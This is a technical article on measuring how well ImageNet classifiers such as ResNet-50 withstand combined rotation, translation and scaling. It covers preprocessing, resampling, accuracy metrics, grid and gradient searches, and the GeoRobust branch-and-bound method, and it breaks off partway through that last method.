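# Measuring how well large ImageNet classifiers withstand combined rotation, translation and scaling

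## Rotation, translation and scaling of an image, and how accuracy under them is scored

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and names what it shows. Researchers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of a fixed set of test photographs that it names correctly. In ordinary use, however, the camera may be slightly crooked, and the object may be off-centre or further away than usual. People hardly notice such differences, but they can cause a classifier to make mistakes. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) found in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that small rotations and translations (shifts up, down or sideways) lower accuracy substantially on their own. Geometric robustness is a classifier's ability to withstand such changes. It is harder to measure when rotation, translation and scaling act together, because each new parameter multiplies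 the number of combinations to test.

### From photograph to prediction

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and the usual classification task on it has 1,000 categories, such as goldfish and great white shark. The standard validation set has 50,000 images. For each image, a model computes one score per category and predicts the category with the highest score.

Before any of that, software has to preprocess the photograph, which can be any size, into the input that the network expects. The documentation for *resnet50* in PyTorch, a widely used programming library for neural networks, describes typical preprocessing for ResNet-50, a network with about 25.6 million trained parameters. The software resizes the photograph to 256 pixels and cuts out the central square of 224 × 224. It rescales the colour values to lie between 0 and 1, then normalises each colour channel by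 subtracting a fixed mean (0.485 for red, 0.456 for green, 0.406 for blue) and dividing the result by a fixed standard deviation (0.229, 0.224 and 0.225). Other models need other steps, and PyTorch's documentation warns that there is no standard way to preprocess images. The choice of steps can by itself change a robustness score.

Clean accuracy is the share of untransformed test images that the model classifies correctly after this preprocessing. PyTorch offers two sets of trained weights for ResNet-50, with clean accuracies of 76.13% and 80.858%. Both use the same architecture and number of parameters. They differ mainly in the training recipe (the data, augmentation, schedule and other settings of the training run), and the resize is also slightly different. There is no reason to expect the two to be equally robust.

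### One matrix for all three changes

Give every pixel a position (x, y), measured from the centre of the image. A rotation by an angle θ, a uniform scaling by s and a shift by (t_x, t_y) then fit into a matrix with two rows and three columns:

$$
\begin{pmatrix} x_{\text{source}} \\ y_{\text{source}} \end{pmatrix} =
\begin{pmatrix} s\cos\theta & -s\sin\theta & t_x \\ s\sin\theta & s\cos\theta & t_y \end{pmatrix}
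\begin{pmatrix} x_{\text{output}} \\ y_{\text{output}} \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}
$$

The factor s multiplies all four entries of the left-hand block, which preserves the image's proportions. The 1 at the bottom of the last column is there only to add the shifts. An evaluation fixes a range for each parameter, and all combinations within those ranges make up its transformation set. For instance, *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) allows rotations of up to 20° either way, scale factors from 0.9 to 1.1, and shifts of up to 22.4 pixels along each axis, a tenth of the side length of a 224-pixel image.

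The matrix maps each position in the output image back to a position in the source image. If software instead pushed each source pixel forward to its new place, a rotated grid would not line up with the output grid, so some output pixels would receive several values and others none. Going backwards, the software visits each output pixel once, computes where in the source its colour should come from, and copies that colour. *Geometric Image Transformations*, in the manual of the computer-vision library OpenCV, explains that this order avoids sampling artefacts. Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015) built the same backward mapping into a neural-network component in *Spatial Transformer Networks*. Engstrom and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both use that component to produce their transformed test images.

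A matrix scale s below 1 enlarges the content and cuts off the margins, while a scale above 1 shrinks the content. With s = 0.9 and no rotation or shift, for example, an output pixel at the right-hand edge, 112 pixels from the centre, takes its colour from a source position 100.8 pixels from the centre. The output therefore shows only the middle 90% of the source in each direction, enlarged by 1/0.9, or about 1.11, to fill the frame. In OpenCV the same scale can have the opposite effect, because its function for such transformations treats the matrix as a forward map and inverts it first unless the programmer sets a flag. The two conventions give nearly the same range of sizes when s runs from 0.9 to 1.1, since one resizes the content by factors from 0.9 to 1.1 and the other by factors from 0.909 to 1.111. If the range lay entirely on one side of 1, one convention would test enlargement and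 the other shrinking.

The order of operations also matters. A rotation of 30°, a scaling by 0.9 and a shift of 20 pixels to the right take the output pixel at (100, 0) to (86.6, 50.0), then (77.9, 45.0), then (97.9, 45.0), where the software looks up the colour. If the shift comes first, the pixel goes to (120, 0), then (103.9, 60.0), then (93.5, 54.0). The two source positions are 10 pixels apart, although the parameters are the same. Only the shift needs a fixed place in the order, because a uniform scaling and a rotation about the same centre give the same result in either order.

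Engstrom and colleagues rotate about the centre and then translate, using a formula that describes where the content goes. The documentation of PyTorch's *affine* function also puts the translation after the rotation. A backward matrix maps output positions to input positions. If it rotates, scales and then shifts, the content shifts first, then turns the other way and changes size. In that order, a shift of 22.4 pixels along each axis followed by a turn of 20° displaces the content by 13.4 pixels along one axis and by 28.7 along the other, which exceeds the nominal limit. Two evaluations with identical stated ranges can therefore cover somewhat different sets of transformations.

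Printed formulas need checking for the same reason. In the matrix in Wang and colleagues' paper, the scale factor multiplies the cosines but not the sines. The matrix still rotates and scales uniformly, but by amounts that differ from the nominal ones. For example, a nominal rotation of 20° with a scale of 0.9 gives an actual rotation of 22.0° with a scale of 0.912. If their code follows the printed matrix, the discrepancy is small within their ranges, but anyone trying to reproduce a particular worst transformation from its parameters would need to know about it.

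### Colours between pixels, and pixels without a source

Source positions such as (97.9, 45.0) rarely fall exactly on a pixel. Bilinear sampling fills the gap with a weighted average. For a source position (x, y), the pixel in column m and row n gets the weight

$$\max(0,\,1-|x-m|)\cdot\max(0,\,1-|y-n|),$$

which is above zero only for the pixels immediately around the position, at most four of them. Suppose the position is (10.25, 20.4), counting columns and rows from a corner this time. The pixels in columns 10 and 11 of row 20 have brightness 80 and 120, and those below them in row 21 have 160 and 40. Their weights are 0.45, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.10, which add up to 1, and the output value is 36 + 18 + 48 + 4 = 106. Nearest-neighbour sampling, a cruder method that copies the closest pixel, would give 80. PyTorch's *affine* function uses nearest-neighbour sampling unless the programmer chooses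 otherwise, while the library's lower-level sampling function uses bilinear.

Averaging can slightly blur the image. A shift by a whole number of pixels leaves the brightness values unchanged, but a shift by half a pixel replaces each value with the mean of two neighbours. Alternating black and white pixel columns would turn into even grey. Shrinking the content can lose fine detail, because the sampled positions lie further apart than the source pixels and detail can fall between them. Jaderberg and colleagues warn that bilinear sampling can cause aliasing (false patterns) when it reduces an image. Accuracy under rotation, translation and scaling therefore always depends in part on resampling, whose effects are hard to separate from those of the transformations themselves.

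Some output pixels have no source in the original image. For example, if an image that extends 112 pixels from its centre in each direction is rotated by 20°, the output corner at (112, 112) refers to the source position (66.9, 143.6), which is outside the image. Software has to assign these pixels a value, called the border fill. PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.grid_sample* can use zeros, repeat the edge pixels, or mirror the content near the edge. Engstrom and colleagues fill with black in their main experiments. A fill of zero means black if applied before normalisation, but the average colour if applied afterwards, because normalisation subtracts the mean.

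An image can be translated without inventing any pixels. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) resize images to 256 × 256 and move a 224-pixel crop window within them, so that a new column of the real scene enters on one side as a column leaves on the other. This crop shift resembles the effect of turning a camera slightly, but a central crop has a spare margin of only 16 pixels on each side.

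### What the scores count

The simplest score after clean accuracy is random-transformation accuracy. The evaluator draws one transformation from the set at random for each image and counts the correct predictions. Worst-case accuracy is much stricter, because an image counts only if the model classifies it correctly under every transformation in the set, which can contain thousands. If a correct prediction scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, random-transformation accuracy is the average score over all images and transformations, while worst-case accuracy is the average of each image's lowest score.

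Consistency is computed without the true label. For translations, Shifman and Weiss define it as the probability that a random translation from the allowed set leaves the model's prediction the same as on the original image. They also define a worst-case version, the share of images whose prediction stays the same under every allowed translation, which cannot exceed the consistency. Both definitions also apply to rotations and scalings.

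The margin is a more detailed measure than any of these counts. It is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, and it is negative when the model errs. If the correct class scores 7.1 and the next highest class scores 6.4, the margin is 0.7. Ignoring ties, the model classifies an image correctly under every transformation in the set exactly when the image's smallest margin over the set is above zero, so measuring worst-case accuracy becomes a minimisation problem for each image. A search can also use decreases in the margin to move towards a misclassification, which it cannot do if it only knows that each prediction is correct.

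Verified accuracy is the share of images for which some method shows that no transformation in the set causes an error. The strength of this evidence depends on the method. Wang and colleagues count an image as verified when their lower bound on its smallest margin exceeds zero, but they estimate that bound from the margins at the points they tested. Other methods prove the result or establish it with a stated probability.

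An invented example shows how far the scores can diverge. It uses four transformations, one of which leaves the image unchanged, and the cells contain the model's predictions.

| True class | No change | Rotated | Shifted | Reduced | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | dog | dog | dog | dog | 0.8 |
| cat | cat | cat | fox | cat | −0.3 |
| cup | cup | cup | cup | bowl | −0.5 |
| bus | truck | truck | truck | truck | −2.1 |
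| owl | hawk | owl | owl | owl | −0.4 |

Clean accuracy is 3 out of 5, or 60%. Of the 20 predictions, 13 are correct, so the expected random-transformation accuracy is 65%. Worst-case accuracy is 20%, because only the dog is always classified correctly. Consistency is 75%, because in 15 of the 20 cells the prediction matches the one for the unchanged image. The bus contributes four of those 15 although the model never classifies it correctly, and the owl contributes only one although the model is right three times out of four. The worst-case counterpart of consistency is 40%, because the prediction never changes for two of the five images, the dog and the bus. Verified accuracy for the same model is 20% if the verification method can prove that the dog's margin never falls below 0.2, but 0% if the method gives a looser bound, say −0.1.

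Accuracy under random transformations can exceed accuracy on clean images. Engstrom and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on randomly rotated and shifted images, and it scored 68.60% under random transformations and 65.96% on unmodified images.

### Incomplete searches and nested sets

Rotation angles, shifts and scale factors vary continuously, so nobody can try every combination. A practical evaluation searches for failures within a query budget, which is the number of transformed copies of one image that it may show the model. The measured accuracy can be too high but not too low. Every failure the search finds is real, since the transformation belongs to the set, but an image whose failures it misses entirely is wrongly counted as correct. In the example, an evaluator who tries only the unchanged and the rotated images will report 60%. Adding the shift lowers the figure to 40%, and adding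 the reduction lowers it to the true 20%.

The size of the error depends on how rare the failures are, because a search with few tries can easily miss isolated ones. If the model misclassifies an image under 5% of the transformations, ten independent random tries miss all of these failures with probability 0.95¹⁰, about 60%, while a hundred tries miss them with probability 0.6%.

Sometimes an incomplete search can be seen from a published table alone. The same augmented ResNet-50 of Engstrom and colleagues scored 65.96% on clean images and 66.05% against a search that follows the gradient of the model's loss. The transformation set includes the untransformed image (no rotation, no shift), so the true worst-case accuracy cannot exceed the clean accuracy. The search must therefore have missed failures that it could have found by leaving some images unchanged. The gap is only 0.09 percentage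 points, but an exhaustive search over a grid of rotations and shifts reduced the same model's accuracy to 32.90%.

If one set of transformations contains another, any image the model classifies correctly under every transformation in the larger set is also classified correctly under every transformation in the smaller one. Enlarging the set therefore cannot raise the true worst-case accuracy, provided that the images, model, preprocessing and border fill stay the same. It can raise the accuracy under random transformations, because the added transformations may be easy ones.

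Wang and colleagues report an accuracy under combined scaling and translation that is too high. Against a ResNet-50 with a clean accuracy of 74%, random search gave 59% for scaling alone, 57% for translation alone and 60% for the two combined. The combined set contains both of the others, so its true worst-case accuracy can be at most 57%, and random search overstated it by at least three percentage points (author's arithmetic). This happened even though the combined search used 6,000 queries per image and the translation search used 4,000. The paper's shorter version of the table gives 59% for random search on translation, which would still make 60% too high. Grid search on the combined set gave 57%, which is consistent with the limit.

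The rule does not help when neither set of transformations contains the other. Engstrom and colleagues allow rotations of up to 30° but no scaling, while Wang and colleagues stop at 20° and add scaling, so a lower score in one evaluation than in the other would not by itself show that a model is weaker.

### Sampling error

Even with a perfect search, the measured accuracy depends on which images the evaluator tested. Each image contributes a 1 or a 0, so if the true accuracy is p, the standard error of the average over n randomly chosen images is √(p(1−p)/n). This error is largest at p = 0.5, and many worst-case accuracies are near 0.5.

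| Test images | Standard error at p = 0.5 | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | ±9.8 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | ±4.4 points |
| 50,000 | 0.22 points | ±0.44 points |

With 100 images per model, accuracies of 46% and 52% are hardly distinguishable if each model was tested on its own random sample. Testing both models on the same images helps, because only the images on which they disagree contribute to the difference. If two models are each right on half of 500 images and disagree on a tenth of them, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points, against 3.2 points for two separate samples. Few papers report the number of disagreements, so readers usually have to use the less precise standard error for separate samples.

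The nested-set rule must hold for every image, and therefore for any fixed collection of images, so sampling error cannot explain a violation. The standard error also doesn't account for failures that the search misses. With 50,000 images and a weak search, the standard error can be small even though the measured accuracy is too high.

### Whether the label survives

All the accuracy scores depend on the assumption that an image's original label is still correct after the image is transformed. Engstrom and colleagues point out that visual similarity has no rigorous definition. They rely instead on the observation that people usually see an image as similar after a small rotation or translation, and they keep their ranges fairly small for that reason. The assumption seems right for most photographs of most objects at moderate angles and shifts.

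The original label most plainly stops applying when the transformation pushes the object out of the picture. With a matrix scale of 0.9 and a shift of 22.4 pixels along both axes, the output shows about 85% of the source in each direction, or 72% of its area. A bird in the corner of the photograph may be gone, and the model is then marked wrong for failing to name it. Shifman and Weiss guard against this by testing only on images in which the labelled object stays fully visible in every crop they use. This is a sound precaution, but it favours photographs with a compact, well-centred object, which may be easier to classify than the rest.

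Some classes depend on orientation. A handwritten 6 turned upside down, for example, becomes a 9. ImageNet's categories are mostly animals and everyday objects, and rotations of 20° or 30° probably change few of their labels, but a test that included half-turns would require checking each class. Consistency has the same problem even though it ignores the true label, because it penalises a model for changing its prediction even when the rotation has changed the correct label.

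Measured worst-case accuracy is too low when transformations leave images that no longer match their labels, and too high when the evaluation misses transformations that the model misclassifies. There is no reason to think these errors cancel, and a wider set of transformations tends to make both worse.

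## Searching a grid of rotations and translations on ResNet-50

Engstrom and colleagues presented a measurement at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2019 that several later studies have copied. The team tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures of 299 × 299 pixels, combining rotations of up to 30° either way with shifts of up to 24 pixels along each axis. The largest shift is 8% of the width, which they round to 10%. They did not scale the pictures, and they filled the empty areas with black.

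Three parameters are few enough to cover with a grid. The evaluation used five horizontal shifts (−24, −12, 0, 12 and 24 pixels), the same five vertical shifts, and 31 angles spaced 2° apart, giving 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 transformed copies of each image. Engstrom and colleagues compared this grid search with two others. Worst-of-10 tries ten random transformations from the same ranges and keeps the most damaging. Gradient search starts from one random transformation and takes 200 small steps, each in the direction that most increases the model's loss (a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label).

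### Accuracy at one, ten and 775 queries

Engstrom and colleagues ran all the searches on four versions of ResNet-50 that differ only in their training. Each figure is an accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Clean | One random transformation | Worst-of-10 | Grid of 775 | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.96 | 63.39 | 47.83 | 31.42 | 63.12 |
| Standard, without random crops | 70.81 | 59.09 | 35.52 | 16.52 | 55.93 |
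| Random rotations to 30°, shifts to 24 pixels | 65.96 | 68.60 | 50.62 | 32.90 | 66.05 |
| Random rotations to 40°, shifts to 32 pixels | 66.19 | 67.58 | 51.11 | 33.86 | 66.14 |

Of the images that the standard model originally got right, nearly 59% fail somewhere on the grid (author's arithmetic).

The columns for one, ten and 775 queries form a rough budget curve, and comparing the first two shows that failures are concentrated in some of the images. If every image had the same 36.6% chance of failing at each random draw, and the draws were independent, only about 1% of the images (0.6339¹⁰) would still be correct after ten draws. If each image failed either always or never, accuracy would stay at 63.39%. The actual figure is 47.83%, about three quarters of the way from the first result to the second (author's arithmetic). Some of this concentration is unsurprising, because the model misclassifies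 24% of the images before they are transformed and probably still misclassifies most of those afterwards.

At least 16.4% of all images survive worst-of-10 but fail somewhere on the grid (author's arithmetic). Most of these images must fail for less than a fifth of their transformations, because an image that fails for a fifth has only an 11% chance of surviving ten draws. Engstrom and colleagues counted the failing grid points for each image and found that most images had only a few, while a significant minority failed at 20% or more of the points.

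The number of transformations tried per image also affects comparisons between models. Leaving out random crops during training seems to lower accuracy by 4.3 percentage points with one random transformation, 12.3 with ten, and 14.9 on the full grid of 775. The model trained with rotations up to 30° leads the standard model by 5.2, 2.8 and 1.5 points at the same three budgets (all differences are the author's arithmetic). Testing only one random transformation per image would therefore underrate random cropping and overrate random rotation. These three budgets give no sign that either trend has stopped at 775.

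### Why following the gradient fails

Gradient search lowered the standard model's accuracy to 63.12%, barely below the 63.39% from a single random transformation. Worst-of-10 lowered accuracy much further with ten queries, and it needs only the model's outputs, whereas gradient search needs access to the model's internals. The gradient search steps were long enough, since 200 of them can cross the whole range of each parameter.

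Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for a few random images as a function of rotation and sideways shift, and found many separate peaks, most of them low. A search that always climbs will stop at the peak nearest its starting point, where the model may still classify the image correctly. They also tested each of 50 random ImageNet pictures at many angles and marked the angles that caused an error. The failing angles do not form one continuous block. The model may misclassify a picture at one angle, classify it correctly at a slightly larger one and misclassify it again further on, so success at two angles is weak evidence that the model will succeed at the angles between them.

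This differs from the better-known adversarial attacks that change each pixel value very slightly, where gradient methods consistently find changes with a high loss. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that the small number of parameters makes the low peaks a serious obstacle. When a search over many thousands of pixel values gets stuck in one direction, it can usually still improve in another, but a search over an angle and two shifts has few other directions to try. On MNIST, a dataset of small handwritten digits, they found fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the gradient gives almost no direction.

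*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) confirmed this weakness of gradient search on smaller images. One of its models for CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes, scored 89.87% against gradient search but 69.74% against a 775-point grid. Testing with this kind of gradient search alone can therefore greatly overestimate worst-case accuracy.

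### Rotation and translation, separately and together

Engstrom and colleagues also ran the grid search with shifts only and with rotations only. The last row of the next table is for a model they trained on the worst of ten random transformations of each image.

| Training | Shifts only | Rotations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.42 | 44.98 | 31.42 |
| Random rotations to 30°, shifts to 24 pixels | 45.72 | 47.25 | 32.90 |
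| Worst-of-10, same ranges | 61.18 | 61.06 | 52.76 |

The model with random augmentation is 14.7 points less accurate than the standard model when the images are only shifted, but 1.5 points more accurate when they are also rotated. Of the images each model classifies correctly under every shift, the standard model misclassifies almost half when rotation is added, and the augmented model misclassifies 28% (author's arithmetic).

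The worst-of-10 model is an even clearer case, beating the standard model by less than a point on shifts, 16 points on rotations and 21 on both together. Nobody could have predicted these differences on the joint grid from the shift results. The rotation results are a better guide, but they still understate the 21-point difference. Many evaluations report each transformation separately, and therefore give little information about the combination beyond an upper limit on accuracy.

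### Lost content and black borders

The failures might come from content leaving the frame, or from the black fill that replaces it, rather than from difficulty recognizing rotated objects.

To test the first explanation, that accuracy drops mainly because content is lost, Engstrom and colleagues placed each photograph on a larger black canvas before transforming it, so that nothing was cut off, and trained new models on these images. With standard training, clean accuracy was still 73.60%, but accuracy on transformed images was lower than without the canvas: 46.59% under random transformations, 29.51% under worst-of-10 and 15.38% on the grid. So models fail even when the whole photograph remains visible. However, the canvas does not isolate the effect of rotation and shift, because it surrounds the photograph with a black frame that moves with every transformation. Shifts alone reduced accuracy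 to 28.03%, against 60.42% without the canvas. A model trained with the frame in its usual place probably comes to rely on it.

Random augmentation also looks more beneficial on the canvas. Without the canvas, the model trained with rotations up to 30° trailed the standard one by 14.7 points on shifts, but with it, the model leads by 17.3. Its lead on the joint grid grows from 1.5 points to 13.1 (author's arithmetic). The original images, the ranges and the augmentation are the same in both experiments, so the apparent benefit of augmentation depends heavily on how the evaluation treats the edges.

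To test the second explanation, Engstrom and colleagues replaced the black fill with mirrored content, though only on CIFAR-10. Their standard model scored 8.08% on the grid with black fill and 5.37% with mirrored fill, so black pixels are not necessary for the failures either. The difference between these scores may mean little, since their main table lists 2.80% with black fill for a model of the same clean accuracy. The fill mattered much more for models trained on rotated and shifted images. One trained with black fill scored 59.87% when tested with black fill and 40.55% with mirrored fill. Another, trained with mirrored fill, scored 53.95% with mirrored fill and 41.46% with black. A model that alternated between the two in training scored 56.95% with black fill and 52.60% with mirrored fill, close to the better figure in each test.

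These tests show that lost content can't fully explain the results on ImageNet, and that black borders can't fully explain those on CIFAR-10. They don't show how much each contributes to the 31.42%, since any fill adds artificial edges. They also suggest that augmented training helps a model partly by making it familiar with one particular kind of border.

### Training and voting against the worst case

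Worst-of-10 training uses the random search during training. For each image, the program draws ten random transformations and updates the model on the one with the highest loss. This takes about six times as long as standard training, because each step needs ten evaluations and one update instead of one of each. A full grid search at every step would take hundreds of times as long. The resulting ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 76.14% on clean images, slightly above the standard model's, and 52.76% on the grid. Widening the training ranges to 40° and 32 pixels gave a grid accuracy of 50.23%, so wider augmentation did not help further on ImageNet, although it did on CIFAR-10.

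Majority voting does not change the trained model. It classifies several random variants of each image, with rotations up to 15° and shifts up to 5% of the image size, and outputs the most common prediction. It raised the standard model's grid accuracy from 31.42% to 40.21% and lowered its clean accuracy from 75.96% to 73.19%. Combined with worst-of-10 training, it reached 56.45% on the grid, the best ImageNet result in the paper. Training, voting and testing all used the same kind of transformations with the same black fill, so some of that gain might disappear with a different fill.

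Gradient search is more useful in training than in testing, presumably because training needs only reasonably hard examples, while a test needs the worst one. Yang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models with an added penalty for differences between the outputs for an image and its transformed copy. With one such penalty, grid accuracy was 77.80% when gradient search chose the copy and 75.90% when worst-of-10 did. Without any penalty, worst-of-10 was slightly better, at 71.17% against 69.74%.

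Training against tiny pixel changes gives little or no protection against rotations and translations. The CIFAR-10 model that Engstrom and colleagues trained this way had 6.02% accuracy on the grid, and the training reduced their MNIST model's grid accuracy from 26.02% to 1.20%. In *You can't have it all*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020) tested datasets up to Tiny ImageNet and found that robustness to random rotations and translations fell steadily as the pixel changes used in training grew.

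### Measuring the smallest transformation that changes the prediction

A grid search fixes the ranges in advance and asks how many images survive. One can instead measure, for each image, how large a transformation has to be before the prediction changes. Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, defined this quantity for an image I and a classifier f as

$$
\Delta(I) = \min_{\tau} \frac{d(e,\tau)}{\lVert I\rVert}
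\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(I_\tau)\neq f(I),
$$

where τ is a transformation, I_τ is the transformed image, e is the transformation that changes nothing, and ‖I‖ is the square root of the sum of squared pixel values. A classifier's score is the average of Δ over many images, and a higher score means more robustness. The definition uses the model's original prediction and ignores the true label, as consistency does.

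To define the distance d, Fawzi and Frossard imagine the image moving gradually from its original state to the transformed one, and add up the small pixel differences along the way. The distance is the smallest total over all possible routes. Defining it is difficult because degrees, pixels and scale factors have no common unit, so they can't simply be added up. Comparing the original and transformed images pixel by pixel doesn't work either, because once an object no longer overlaps its old position, moving it further adds nothing to the difference.

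Their program, also called Manitest, lays a grid over the transformation parameters and visits its points in order of increasing distance until the prediction changes. It handles rotation, translation and scaling together, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of parameters, and they applied it only to MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, adding a third layer to a small network reduced its error only from 25.0% to 22.7% but made it considerably more robust, so accuracy on clean images is a poor substitute for measuring robustness directly.

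Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, extended the approach to ImageNet with a gradient method called ManiFool. At each step, ManiFool computes which pixel changes would most reduce the current class's lead over a chosen rival class. It then applies the small transformation that comes closest to producing those changes, and repeats until the prediction changes. It does this for several likely rival classes and keeps the smallest transformation it finds. In tests on 5,000 validation images, robustness rose with depth within the ResNet family and within VGG, an older family. This pattern did not always hold across families, since ResNet-18 was less robust than the shallower VGG-16. The ranking also depended on the test, as ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 did better relative to the VGG networks under random transformations than under the smallest transformations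 that changed the prediction.

Engstrom and colleagues object that it is unclear how close a method like ManiFool comes to the smallest transformation that fools the model, because the loss has many local maxima. They also find the distance harder to interpret than a range in degrees and pixels, which seems right, since few people could picture what a score of 1.3 means. The first objection is more serious because if ManiFool stops at a transformation larger than necessary, the model's score is too high. A network whose loss has more local maxima could then rank above an equally robust one with a smoother loss.

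The two groups worked at about the same time, so *Geometric robustness of deep networks* contains no direct answer, but it does contain a partial one. ManiFool chooses the length of each step to reduce the lead as much as possible, and it carries over some of the previous step's direction, which helps it to pass small obstacles. Kanbak and colleagues also compared it with Manitest on 1,000 MNIST images:

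| Transformations | ManiFool score | Manitest score |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 1.68 | 1.54 |
| Rotation and translation | 1.40 | 1.33 |
| Scaling and translation | 1.41 | 1.32 |
| All three | 1.26 | 1.25 |

The gradient method's scores are between 1% and 9% too high relative to Manitest (author's arithmetic), and with all three transformations it took 3.1 seconds per image, compared with 29.5 for Manitest. This is better than one might expect, since the gradient search of Engstrom and colleagues performed badly even on MNIST, leaving an accuracy of 79.84% where the grid left 26.02%. But the comparison with Manitest covers only one small network on handwritten digits. Manitest was too slow for the ImageNet networks, so the objection still stands for them, and they matter most here. An advantage of grid search is that its main source of error, the spacing of the points, is easy to state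 and vary.

### Between the grid points, and a fourth parameter

In Engstrom and colleagues' grid, a shift can be up to 6 pixels from the nearest tested value along each axis, or 8.5 pixels diagonally. An angle is never more than 1° from a tested one, and a 1° rotation moves a pixel at the middle of an edge by only 2.6 pixels (author's arithmetic). The grid is therefore much coarser for shifts than for rotations. Because it can miss more damaging shifts between the tested values, the true worst-case accuracy of the standard model is probably somewhat below 31.42%.

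Yang and colleagues measured the effect of grid spacing directly, though not on ImageNet. They replaced their 775-point grid with one of 7,500 points, using ten shifts per axis and 75 angles. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.5 points on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of house-number photographs. They considered this minor and kept the coarser grid. The drop may well be larger on ImageNet, because their images were only 32 pixels wide, so even the coarse grid had steps of 1.5 pixels. Their models had also been trained against such transformations, which may leave fewer isolated failures.

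*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) later used a grid with finer shifts on ImageNet. It had nine shifts per axis, 4 pixels apart and up to 16 pixels either way, with the same 31 angles and black fill, for a total of 2,511 points. The paper compared ResNets with vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and process them as a sequence. Transformers with 16-pixel patches held up about as well as ResNets of comparable size, even though a shift smaller than a patch changes the contents of every patch. Transformers with 32-pixel patches lost much more accuracy. The test used 1,000 images, enough to show large differences but not differences of one or two percentage points.

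Even 4-pixel steps miss very small movements. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) reports worst-case accuracy on ImageNet under crop shifts and under shifts in steps of a sixth of a pixel. A transformer designed to respond consistently to fractional shifts outperformed several other transformers in both tests. The older grid includes some fractional movement, because any rotation moves most pixels by a fractional number of pixels. But it contains only 25 unrotated copies of each image, all shifted by multiples of 12 pixels.

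Adding scaling would multiply each of these counts. Five scale factors from 0.9 to 1.1 turn 775 points into 3,875, or 194 million predictions for the 50,000 validation images instead of 39 million. Moving from one scale factor to the next would still shift a pixel at the middle of an edge by 7.5 pixels. With translations in one-pixel steps, the same five scale factors and 31 angles require 372,155 copies of each image (all author's arithmetic). It is hard to guess how much scaling would lower a ResNet-50's accuracy from the MNIST comparison, where adding it to rotation and translation lowered the Manitest score only from 1.33 to 1.25. A regular grid also uses as many queries on ranges where the model is never close to an error as on ranges where it often fails, whereas branch and bound subdivides only the ranges where an error still seems possible.

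## Searching all three transformations at once by branch and bound

Wang and colleagues presented GeoRobust, a program that does this kind of search, at the AI conference AAAI in 2023. For each image, it looks for the combination of rotation, scaling and shifts that gives the smallest margin. It needs only the model's output scores, so it can test any architecture. The team claims that GeoRobust is guaranteed to find the worst transformation and to provide a lower bound on the margin. It searched well in their tests, but the guarantees are much weaker than they sound, at least with the number of queries they used.

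### Choosing which ranges to divide

Branch and bound divides the transformation set into boxes, each covering some range of every parameter. It works out how low the margin could fall in each box, and spends its next queries where that bound is lowest. Getting such a bound from a few queries requires a limit on how fast the margin can change. The Lipschitz constant K is a limit of this kind: the margins of two transformations a distance d apart differ by at most K × d. Suppose that a query at the centre c of a box returns the margin ℓ(c), and that no point in the box is further than σ from the centre. The margin anywhere in the box is then at least

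$$\ell(c) - K\sigma .$$

This bound is low if the margin at the centre is low or the box is large. A high K therefore sends the search to large, barely explored boxes, while a low K keeps it near the worst transformation found so far.

Nobody knows the smallest valid K for a network like ResNet-50, and computing it exactly is NP-hard and impractical at this size. GeoRobust avoids needing K by using DIRECT, a general optimisation method from 1993. *The DIRECT algorithm* (Jones and Martins, 2020) explains that, in each round, the method divides every box that would have the lowest bound for at least one positive value of K. Suppose a box with σ = 1/2 has a margin of 0.9 at its centre, and two boxes with σ = 1/6 have margins of 0.4 and 0.8. If K is below 1.5, the small box with 0.4 has the lowest bound, and if K is above 1.5, the large box does, so DIRECT divides both. It skips the box with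 0.8 because the other small box has a lower bound whatever K is. It also skips boxes that could improve on the lowest margin so far only by a negligible amount.

Ordinary branch and bound discards a box once a valid bound shows that the box cannot contain the minimum. DIRECT has no valid bound, so it never discards a box. It divides at least one of the largest boxes in every round, so it eventually returns to every box it has skipped.

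Wang and colleagues adapted the selection to graphics processors, which evaluate a batch of images in little more time than a single one. GeoRobust can take the best α boxes of each size instead of only the best one, and the team set α to 2. The rule against negligible improvements still applies, so in the example GeoRobust would again skip the box with 0.8. Its bound is lower than the large box's only if K is below 0.3, and the bound is then above 0.75, far above the 0.4 already found. But if there were a second large box, GeoRobust would now divide that too. Three limits end the search: the number of rounds, the number of queries, and the depth, which is how many times GeoRobust may cut any one range into thirds. For ResNet-50 these were 150 rounds, 2,000 queries and a depth of 6. The depth limit keeps GeoRobust from using its queries on ever smaller boxes around one bad transformation.

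### The first two rounds

GeoRobust rescales each parameter's range to length 1, which turns the transformation set into a four-dimensional cube with the unchanged image at its centre. It queries the centre and then two points for each parameter, a third of the range to either side of the centre.

| Parameter | Allowed range | Values in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | −20° to 20° | −13.3°, 0°, 13.3° |
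| Scale | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.933, 1, 1.067 |
| Horizontal shift | −22.4 to 22.4 pixels | −14.9, 0, 14.9 |
| Vertical shift | −22.4 to 22.4 pixels | −14.9, 0, 14.9 |

The first round takes nine queries, one for the unchanged image and eight that each change a single parameter, so it tests no combinations.

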